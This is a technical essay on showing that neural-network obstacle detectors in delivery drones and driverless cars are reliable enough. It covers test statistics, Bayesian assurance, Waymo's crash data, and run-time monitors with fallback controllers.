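Refuting a claim takes far less data than supporting one. Amazon's two known collisions in 2026 occurred over at least 200,000 deliveries, or about 33,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the true rate were 10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability of two or more collisions in that time would be about 1 in 1,800. Even with 900,000 deliveries, it would be only 1%.

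### What breaks the formula

The formula applies only to independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent. At eight frames a second, 3,000 frames are about six minutes of video, or 37 encounters of ten seconds each. A network that misses the obstacle throughout 5% of encounters, and never fails in the rest, fails 50 times as often as the requirement allows. Yet it has a 15% chance of getting through all 37 encounters, and so all 3,000 frames, without an error.

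Counting encounters can still overstate the evidence. If a team flies towards 300 obstacles ten times each, and detection depends largely on the obstacle, the 3,000 flights provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. If the network never fails in those flights, the team can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose cables make up 5% of encounters in service and the network misses 1 in 20 of them. Missed cables alone would then be 2.5 times the allowance. A test of 3,000 encounters with the right mix contains 150 cables, and the network has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of detecting them all. If the test contains only 30 cables, the chance rises to 21%. Ordinary test sets rarely match real use, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).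 Developers often collect similar numbers of each kind of object, however common it is in service, so that the network learns them all.

Reusing a test weakens it too. If a team tries 20 versions of a network on the same 3,000 encounters, and all are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming their results are independent. Versions of one network resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Tuning has a similar effect, as SMIRK's confidence threshold showed. The final test therefore needs encounters that nobody has used to train, tune or choose the network.

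Finally, analysts have to decide what counts as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a component that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

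In an example from Salako and Muhammad, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed ones. The two misses support a miss rate below 1.3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the log records only "four failures", the bound could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8 in 10,000, depending on how many were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

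### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the reliability that some software needs. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

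*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

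Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure a death rate instead of just bounding it. To estimate the rate within 20% of its true value, the fleet must accumulate (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would bound their rate.

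The argument is sound, but it applies to testing that starts with no prior knowledge. It is also a much smaller problem for the network than for the whole drone, because a developer can test the network on three thousand encounters but cannot fly the drone for three million hours before launch. The developer can therefore test the network and the fallback controller separately and multiply their failure rates, but only with evidence that the two fail independently.

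### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and if the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior the assessor picked for convenience.

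Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended to driverless cars, asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. The method then searches all priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no failures in n trials, the confidence that the system meets its requirement is at least

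θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, there are only two possibilities, that the network just meets the target or that it just misses the requirement. Each trial without a failure makes the first more likely. For the drone, let p be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in the requirement |
|---|---|
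| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can remove the need for most of the testing, but when the evidence is weak, the method requires more testing than the ordinary formula. In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests at all, which is a reason for caution. For the collision limit, prior confidence of 90% in a rate ten times lower than the limit reduces the required testing from 3 million hours to 830,000, which is still over two years of flying for the whole service.

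If the network fails once during testing, the assessor must also state the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly have. If that rate is 1 in a million, the number of encounters needed rises from 830 to about 7,660, which is more than the 4,740 needed under the ordinary formula. The increase is large because, under the worst-case prior, a good network would now almost never fail, so the observed failure is strong evidence that the network is a bad one.

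The argument depends on the source of θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes basing θ on each stage of a network's development, including formal verification. Formal proofs are weak evidence for a neural network that processes camera images, and developers have no long record of obstacle-avoiding networks. Raising θ from 80% to 90% reduces the required testing by 900 encounters, so the reviewer should see the reasons for the figure before the tests begin.

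Zhao, Banks and colleagues also assume that the network and conditions do not change and that trials are independent. They report a common belief that dependence between trials hardly matters when failures are rare. That may be true of separate encounters but not of frames, as the 37 encounters above show. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) discusses how assessors can drop the independence assumption.

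Another option is to launch in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme in which a small fleet operates first, and each period of safe operation supports a safety claim about a limited period ahead. This keeps the early risk small, but the public bears it while the evidence accumulates.

### Rare scenarios and simulation

Testers can also create rare encounters on purpose and correct for this afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. Each result gets a weight:

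weight = share of such encounters in service / share in the test

Suppose a crane stands on the route in 1 in 1,000 encounters. An ordinary test of 3,000 encounters would include about three cranes. A tester who puts a crane in half of the encounters gets 1,500. If the network fails in 30 of those, or 2%, cranes contribute 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate, well within the allowance. The large sample makes the 2% fairly precise, but the 1 in 1,000 is an estimate from outside the test. If cranes are actually ten times as common, they contribute ten times as many failures. The method also speeds up testing only for scenarios that somebody has thought of.

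Most such testing takes place in simulators, because setting up large numbers of real obstacles, such as 1,500 cranes, is impractical. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving and driven about 20 million real miles. Zhao, Huang and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if developers can justify its accuracy, cover enough scenarios and check it against at least some real tests.

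That check takes many real encounters. Suppose a team repeats 300 real encounters in the simulator and finds no real failure that the simulator missed. By the 3/p rule, such misses could still occur in up to 1% of encounters, ten times the failure rate allowed for the drone. To bring the figure below 1 in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 real encounters, which would be enough to test the drone without a simulator.

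A team can validate a simulator by comparing the distances at which the network first reports each obstacle in real and simulated tests. Every encounter yields a distance, even if nothing goes wrong, so this works much better than comparing passes and failures. If the distances agree closely for trees, poles and cables, the team has some reason to trust the simulator in conditions between those it tested. It still has to assume that the simulator is also accurate for the rare late detections that cause collisions.

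### The Liverpool method

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe a method, developed mainly at the University of Liverpool, that treats the mix of inputs in service as part of the calculation. It estimates the probability that a network misclassifies the next input, in four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
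2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in service. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. The method replaces each recorded input with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps.
3. Feed the network many random inputs from each cell and measure the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ, where Opᵢ is the frequency of cell i and λᵢ its failure rate.

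A version with three large groups instead of thousands of cells, and invented figures for the delivery drone, shows why the weighting matters.

| Obstacle | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and buildings | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 |
| Poles | 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.125 |
| Cables | 5% | 1 in 50 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.2 |

The network misses its limit of 1 per 1,000 almost entirely because of cables, so extra tests on trees would be wasted.

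Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a network that learned to sort points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.49%, although the network was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary test points. They attribute the gap to the network's consistency within cells. The estimate may also be lower because the method misses some errors. Where a cell contains no recorded points, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct, so it counts no errors even if the network is wrong throughout the cell.

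Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but this figure also needs checking. Their formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate, and it gives the printed figure only if the column labelled "variance" holds standard deviations. If the column holds variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many cells to test them all. The method therefore uses a second network to compress each recorded image into a few numbers, and estimates the operational profile from those numbers. It then tests small variations of a random sample of images and averages the failure rates, giving more weight to the more common images.

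The main application is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks. Its network has to recognise six objects, and a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to one of them. The team trained the network in a large simulated pool and tested it in a model of a real wave tank. They reduced each 256-by-256-pixel colour image to eight numbers. Training the network on deliberately misleading images lowered its estimated failure rate. In a later trial with a real wheeled robot that had to recognise traffic signs, similar training reduced average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and the team warns that it may have made the network less reliable.

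The underwater study does not compare the failure rate with a safety target. The team would base a target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on either. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Huang and colleagues give the detector's average precision for each object. The two columns differ in how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct.

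| Object | At least 50% overlap | At least 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Pipe | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Docking cage | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Floating ball | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Gas canister | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Oil barrel | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The network usually detects the docking cage but often misjudges its position, which matters because the vehicle has to steer into it. The failure rate does not include these position errors because the method covers only labels. Dong and colleagues leave position, timing and tracking to future work.

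They also state their other assumptions. The recorded data must represent real use, inputs must be evenly spread within each cell, and the estimates for different cells must be independent, which they concede is hard to justify. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions. For an obstacle detector, the method also gives a failure rate per image, whereas the drone's requirement is set per encounter. No simple formula converts one into the other when errors persist from frame to frame.

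### What driverless-car mileage can support

Driverless taxis have produced more operating data than any other unmanned vehicle. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
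|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but even 0.03 is far below the human rate of 0.21.

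Waymo's comparison with human drivers is careful but imperfect. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles.

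At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the required 275 million miles, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo says it has driven too little to test deaths separately and counts them with serious injuries. It also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful supporting evidence, but they depend on how accurate the simulation is.

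The figures also cover the whole service, including several kinds of sensor and staff who advise the cars remotely, so they do not isolate the contribution of the neural networks. They pool many software releases, which makes them weaker evidence about the current one. Waymo relies on a separate safety case, rather than these figures, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

Rare obstacles have little effect on such averages. Waymo's cars had no airbag deployments in single-vehicle crashes, which include hitting fixed objects, while human drivers would have had 54. People often have such crashes because they are speeding, drunk or tired, so the result does not show how well the cars detect an unusual barrier. If a Waymo car met a chain across its path once every million miles, the fleet would have had about 271 such encounters. Avoiding the chain every time would show only that the cars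 fail in fewer than 1 in 90 encounters. The cars did hit chains and gates, which led to the 2025 recall, but the injury rates leave out those collisions because they hurt no one.

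## Can the rest of the vehicle catch the network's mistakes?

The safety case allows the example delivery drone's network to fail in 1 in 1,000 encounters because it relies on a simpler fallback controller to take over and prevent a collision in 99% of those failures. Without the fallback, the network could fail in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters, and demonstrating that would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure instead of 3,000.

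Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. The network controls the vehicle while a monitor checks the network, its inputs or the vehicle's movements. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch hands control to the fallback. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the aviation standard of that name, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a thoroughly verified controller protects a high-performance one that nobody can verify as thoroughly. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, called this "using simplicity to control complexity". With run-time assurance, the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so these must be simple enough to verify.

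### Handing over in time

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still stop or turn. For a fallback that brakes, it must switch when the distance to the obstacle falls to

d = v·(T + t) + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, T the interval between checks, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration, and m a margin for sensor error and clearance. With T = 0.1 s, t = 0.2 s, a = 5 m/s² and m = 1.5 m, a drone at 15 m/s must switch at

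15 × 0.3 + 22.5 + 1.5 = 28.5 m.

The normal planner must brake early enough that the drone is already slowing when it reaches the 28.5 m switching distance, or the monitor will interrupt it needlessly. If the planner orders braking at 30 m, the drone covers another 3 m before it slows, so it passes 28.5 m at full speed and the fallback takes over although nothing is wrong. If the planner orders braking at 33 m, the drone starts slowing at 30 m, and the monitor does not intervene because the switching distance shrinks with the speed. With this fallback, the network must therefore report obstacles at more than 31.5 m, not the 30 m in its original requirement.

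The monitor's own sensor must have the same range. With a depth camera that sees 7 m, which is common on research drones, the formula limits the drone to about 6 m/s. If the fallback swerves instead, the monitor must also confirm that the space beside the obstacle is free.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published F3269 in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It divides the protection into four components, which the right-hand column applies to the delivery drone.

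| Component | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other components use them | Compares satellite positions with inertial measurements |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a response | Compares the distance ahead with the switching distance |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected controller | Blocks the network's commands |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle in a safe state | Brakes and hovers |

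These components must meet the level of assurance that the network's task requires. Nagarajan and colleagues also explain the coverage rule, which requires the vehicle to have, at every operating point, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the vehicle safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or prohibit operation at that point. Under this rule, a drone whose monitor depends on a camera with a 7 m range could not fly at 15 m/s, however well its network performed. The developer must also prevent rapid switching between the network and the recovery function, which could happen if the network regained control as soon as the drone had slowed.

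The rule is easiest to meet if the monitor doesn't have to recognise anything. In a cargo drone study by the German Aerospace Center, the run-time assurance system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map to keep it away from populated areas. The monitor needs only a reliable position to check this. To avoid an unmapped crane, it would need information about the crane, but the output of a neural network processing camera images counts as unassured data, which the monitor may not use directly. An input manager can reject a detected obstacle whose position jumps 20 m between frames, but it cannot detect one that the network missed.

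The standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a system for drones over cities. The system runs independently of the unassured autopilot, assesses risk during flight and starts a contingency manoeuvre either automatically or through the pilot. A pilot can help with problems that develop slowly, such as worsening weather along the route, but when an obstacle is nearby, a pilot's two-second response adds 30 m to the switching distance at 15 m/s.

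### Checking the command

A safety filter leaves the network in control and changes its command as little as safety requires. Mathematically, it looks for the command u that minimises

‖u − u_network‖²

among all commands that keep the vehicle safe. A common method, the control barrier function, limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe region. For a drone flying towards a wall, the limit could be

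speed towards the wall ≤ k·(d − c)

where d is the distance to the wall and c the required clearance. With k = 0.5 per second and c = 2 m, the drone may approach at up to 9 m/s when it is 20 m away and 4 m/s when it is 10 m away. If the network requests 12 m/s forwards and 3 m/s to the left at 20 m, the filter changes the command to 9 m/s forwards and leaves the sideways motion alone. Following the limit takes braking of k times the speed, 4.5 m/s² here, which is within the drone's 5 m/s².

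The rule is easy to verify, but it depends on d. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) points out that existing filters assume perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state, or an estimate of known accuracy. If a sensor reports the wall at 20 m when it is at 10 m, the filter allows more than twice the safe speed. If the wall is missing from the data, the filter does nothing.

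The filter built by Zhang, Lei and colleagues raised their drone's success rate in simulation from 52% to 75%. It removed about half of the failures, whereas the delivery drone's fallback has to prevent 99%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simulated scenes were far more cluttered than a delivery route and no filter can save a drone that has flown into a gap with no exit. If the filter takes its distances from the same depth camera as the network, both would also miss glass. The filter must also finish within 10 ms, the interval between the network's commands.

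A filter can also intervene when the command was safe. If the network commands a fast approach to a wall before a turn, the filter slows the drone anyway. A smaller k protects against weaker brakes but makes these interventions more common. At k = 0.25, the filter would limit the drone to 4.5 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall.

Another way to check a command is to compare whole plans. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision avoidance demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. Run-time assurance software predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan, checks whether they stay well clear of each other, and selects a plan. The team tested the software with a network they had deliberately made defective.

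Such a check is useful because a network can make basic errors. Cofer reports that a solver found a case in which a Boeing collision avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A check could catch that error using only geometry, because the other aircraft in the demonstration broadcast its position by radio, but obstacles such as cranes and cables don't broadcast theirs.

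### Checking the input

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training examples, so that the vehicle can stop relying on the network before it makes a mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the traffic-sign detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the images do contain.

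A good detector could flag both fog, which is outside the delivery drone's domain, and an unusual crane, which may be inside the domain but unfamiliar. A thin cable on a clear day is harder to flag because everything else in the picture looks familiar, and the network may miss cables even if its training images included plenty of them.

Sinha and colleagues tested a detector with a fallback on a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, as in the TaxiNet studies. They had trained its network only on clear mornings, and when rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately got worse. All 20 aircraft in the demonstration ran off the runway. Their method sets a limit on the estimation error that the controller can tolerate. The controller then chooses only movements from which a fallback that doesn't use the network can still bring the aircraft to safety. A monitor triggers the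 fallback when its alarm score indicates that the error has exceeded the limit.

In 900 test runs, the monitor almost never triggered falsely, and more than 80% of the runs it interrupted would otherwise have failed. Up to a fifth of the interruptions were unnecessary in hindsight, presumably because an estimate can exceed the limit without the aircraft leaving the runway. A looser limit would trigger fewer interruptions, but the controller would have to drive more cautiously all the time.

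They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded failures. In a simple version, an engineer collects n runs in which perception failed, notes the highest alarm score in each, and sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores. If the next failure arises under the same conditions, the chance that its highest score falls below the threshold, so that the monitor misses it, is 1/(n + 1). An engineer therefore needs at least 99 recorded failures to claim that the monitor catches 99% of failures. That is far fewer examples than it takes to train a network, but the claim does not cover kinds of failure missing from the 99. The alarm also has to come before the vehicle reaches the switching distance.

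Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, object that an unusual image or a large error is not necessarily dangerous. A wrong estimate may not matter when a vehicle is standing still, but can be disastrous for a fast drone. They therefore searched for images that lead to an accident, again with a simulated taxiing aircraft:

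1. They calculated from which positions and headings the aircraft would leave the runway if the network kept steering.
2. They repeated this for morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies.
3. They collected the camera images from the dangerous positions and trained a second network to recognise such images.
4. When this detector raises an alarm, a fallback slows the aircraft.

The detector identified failures better than methods based on prediction error or uncertainty. It added only 10 ms to each control step, lowering the control rate from 33 to 25 steps a second. A drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 15 cm in those 10 ms. But the detector missed failures on runways with yellow lines, which were absent from its training images. A learned detector can therefore fail, like the network it monitors, on scenes that differ from its training data.

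False alarms are a greater problem for a drone in regular service because real failures are rare. With 0.1 encounters per hour and a failure in 1 in 1,000 of them, the network fails once in 10,000 hours. A monitor that checks eight images a second makes 28,800 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would produce about 29 false alarms an hour, or nearly five in every ten-minute flight. If 1 in 10,000 of the resulting manoeuvres hit something, they would cause almost 3,000 times as many collisions as the limit allows. Waiting for four alarms in a row would remove many of these false alarms, but it would delay the response by about half a second, in which a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m. A harmless shadow can also stay in view for longer than that and still cause a false alarm.

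The vehicle can instead measure the conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine readings such as fog, light and speed into a confidence score for a self-parking car's obstacle detector. They also use a program to refine the limits of the car's operating domain from simulated drives, but the resulting rules need checking. If the fog values mean visibility in metres, as they do elsewhere in the paper, one pair of rules accepts visibility below about 2.6 km and rejects anything better when the car is travelling above 57 km/h in heavy rain. The simulated drives probably contained few examples of that combination. An engineer can spot such an error by reading the rules, which is an advantage over a second neural network.

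An input check can also discard a correct detection, as SMIRK's did when it rejected a construction worker whom the detector had found. A drone's input check should therefore trigger a safe response instead of deleting the obstacle.

### Adding a second sensor or network

The third kind of protection gets the same information in a different way. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins protected a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using a neural network. The preferred monitor adds up velocities from satellite navigation. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third uses inertial sensors when the other two are unavailable.

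Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 18 m after a minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²), so this monitor has to start from a recent position supplied by one of the other monitors.

The system continually selects the monitor with the smallest uncertainty and orders the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. After an intervention, the system uses a separate check of whether the images resemble the training data to help decide when the aircraft may resume normal speed. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* also describes the demonstration.

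To produce failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and ran another, trained on afternoon images, at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no rates for missed failures or needless stops, so the results support the design but not a reliability figure such as 99%. The monitors also had a great advantage over those on a drone, because the runway's position was in a database.

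Checking a network's obstacle detection usually requires another sensor that measures the surroundings. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues argue that an aircraft's perception system will probably need several types of sensor in bad weather, because no single type can penetrate all of snow, fog and heavy rain. They also recommend monitors that are built differently from the main network and designed for particular tasks, such as catching missed objects or unfamiliar inputs.

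Different sensors also have different false alarms. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén describe radar images in which clutter looks like obstacles, and warn that a pilot must not take an empty enhanced image as proof that the path is clear. A drone that brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles but reacts to the false alarms of both. Requiring the sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but the drone then misses any obstacle that either sensor misses.

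A cheaper option is to run several networks on the same images and take a majority vote. Developers can train the networks on different data or build them differently. Suppose each of three networks misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses were independent, two or more networks would miss the same obstacle only 0.03% of the time. But if fog or thin cables cause all three to miss the same 0.5% of obstacles, the vote misses at least 0.5%, so the two extra networks at best halve the miss rate.

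### When both systems miss the same obstacle

The drone stays within its limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour only if the fallback misses at most 1% of the network's failures. If it misses 10% of them, the collision rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The percentage missed has to be measured in encounters where the network has already failed, because these tend to be hard for other systems too.

Suppose the fallback's range sensor detects 99% of all obstacles. Cables make up 5% of encounters, and the sensor misses 20% of them but detects every other obstacle. Cables also account for 80% of the network's failures. The table gives the collision rate for different amounts of overlap between the network's failures and the sensor's misses.

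| Relation between the failures | Network failures that the fallback misses | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both have trouble with cables, but not especially with the same ones | 16% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The sensor misses every cable that the network misses | 80% | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The range sensor has a 99% detection rate in every row. If the last row were true, multiplying the two separately measured failure rates in a safety case would still give the first row's result, which would underestimate collisions by a factor of 80.

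The last row is plausible for the thinnest cables. At 25.5 m, they are less than a pixel wide in the camera image. A laser scanner with beams 0.2° apart measures points 9 cm apart at that distance, so a cable usually lies between beams or reflects only a small part of one. Fog causes both sensors to fail in a different way, by reducing contrast in the camera image and scattering the scanner's light. Radar works better in fog, but a thin cable may return only a weak echo.

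Two systems can also share a power supply, a clock, a processor or a faulty map. Amazon's drones at Pendleton shared a faulty software update. Forsberg and colleagues note that putting more functions on a single chip can make common failures harder to analyze.

Directly testing how often the network and the fallback fail together takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback misses at most 1% of the network's failures, a team has to observe about 300 network failures and see the fallback prevent a collision in all of them. If the network fails once every 10,000 flight hours, this takes 3 million flight hours, as many as demonstrating the collision limit for the whole drone. Splitting the drone into two systems therefore makes each easier to test, but the team still has to show how they fail together.

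A team can provoke failures instead, by flying towards cables in poor light or feeding the network blank images. Blank images test whether the switch works and how long it takes. They provide little evidence about whether the network and the other sensor miss the same obstacles, because the obstacle is still clearly visible to the other sensor. Flights towards real cables provide much better evidence, but the team must choose cable thicknesses and backgrounds like those the vehicle will meet in service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) go further in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, arguing that nobody can validate an assumption that two such systems fail independently.

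### When stopping is not safe

A multirotor drone can usually brake and hover, which makes it easier to protect than most vehicles. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving, and circling at 25 m/s with a 30° bank requires a clear area about 220 m across. A boat without power drifts with the current, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Even a hovering drone can wait only until its battery runs out, and it needs a position estimate that still works after the camera fails.

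The choice of fallback depends on what the vehicle can still measure.

| Fallback for a drone | What it relies on | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Position, height and enough battery | Wind, other aircraft, a later forced landing |
| Climb | Clear air above | An overhead cable, as in Huntington Woods |
| Fly back along the same path | An accurate record of the path | Anything that has moved into it |
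| Land nearby | Ground known to be clear | People, roads and trees |
| Cut the power | Nobody below | The falling drone |

Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose obstacle detector fails over trees or a road, where landing immediately would create a new danger. They define a recovery set as the states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the failed perception system. For instance, a drone on the ground in a field no longer needs an obstacle detector to avoid a mid-air collision. During normal flight, the controller accepts only plans from which the drone can still reach such a state.

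The fallback's range limits where a delivery drone may fly. If the fallback can steer by satellite navigation for 20 seconds at 5 m/s, the route must stay within 100 m of a clear landing site and have a mapped, obstacle-free path to it. A street of gardens and parked cars may have no such site, in which case the developer would have to choose another route or add a separate sensor for landing. As the collision with the cart at Pendleton showed, the developer also has to test the fallback's manoeuvres as thoroughly as the network's.

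Cutting the power can be the best option if it confines the crash to empty ground. The German cargo drone's geofence rule works because the aircraft flies over unpopulated areas. Over a town, the same rule would be sure to bring the drone down to prevent a collision that might not have happened, and a drone the size of Amazon's weighs 35 kg.

### Simple guards or a more trustworthy network

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that assurance should rest mainly on systems outside the network. In their dependability view, a critical component is acceptable only if engineers understand its behaviour almost completely, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend treating the network as untrusted and surrounding it with several layers of less complex systems, or guards, some of them conventional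 components with strong assurance. They call this the safe use of AI, in contrast to attempts to build safe AI, which they think typically provide little credible assurance.

The opposing view is that developers should put the effort into the network itself, with better data, training, tests and proofs. The best argument for this is that a guard also needs to detect the obstacle. A guard that can reliably detect a cable in front of any background already does the network's job. If it uses another network to do so, the developer has two networks to assure. Cofer, whose team built the taxiing monitors, also questions whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues expect such monitors to be extremely difficult to design, and conclude that only the most valuable uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems justify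 the effort.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need AI for perception. They would make it different from the main system, and call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This is demanding because demonstrating high reliability takes the same long tests as before. A guard's task is easier than the main network's in one respect, though, because it only has to establish that something solid is ahead. It doesn't have to name the object or plan a route, so it can tolerate wrong labels.

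The two positions suit different obstacles. A crane or a building returns a strong signal to a range sensor, and the rule "brake if anything is within 28.5 m" is simple enough to verify completely. A guard using this rule could plausibly have prevented the collisions in Tolleson regardless of the network's output, if its sensor had enough range. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is better for these obstacles because better training cannot make a network as transparent as such a guard.

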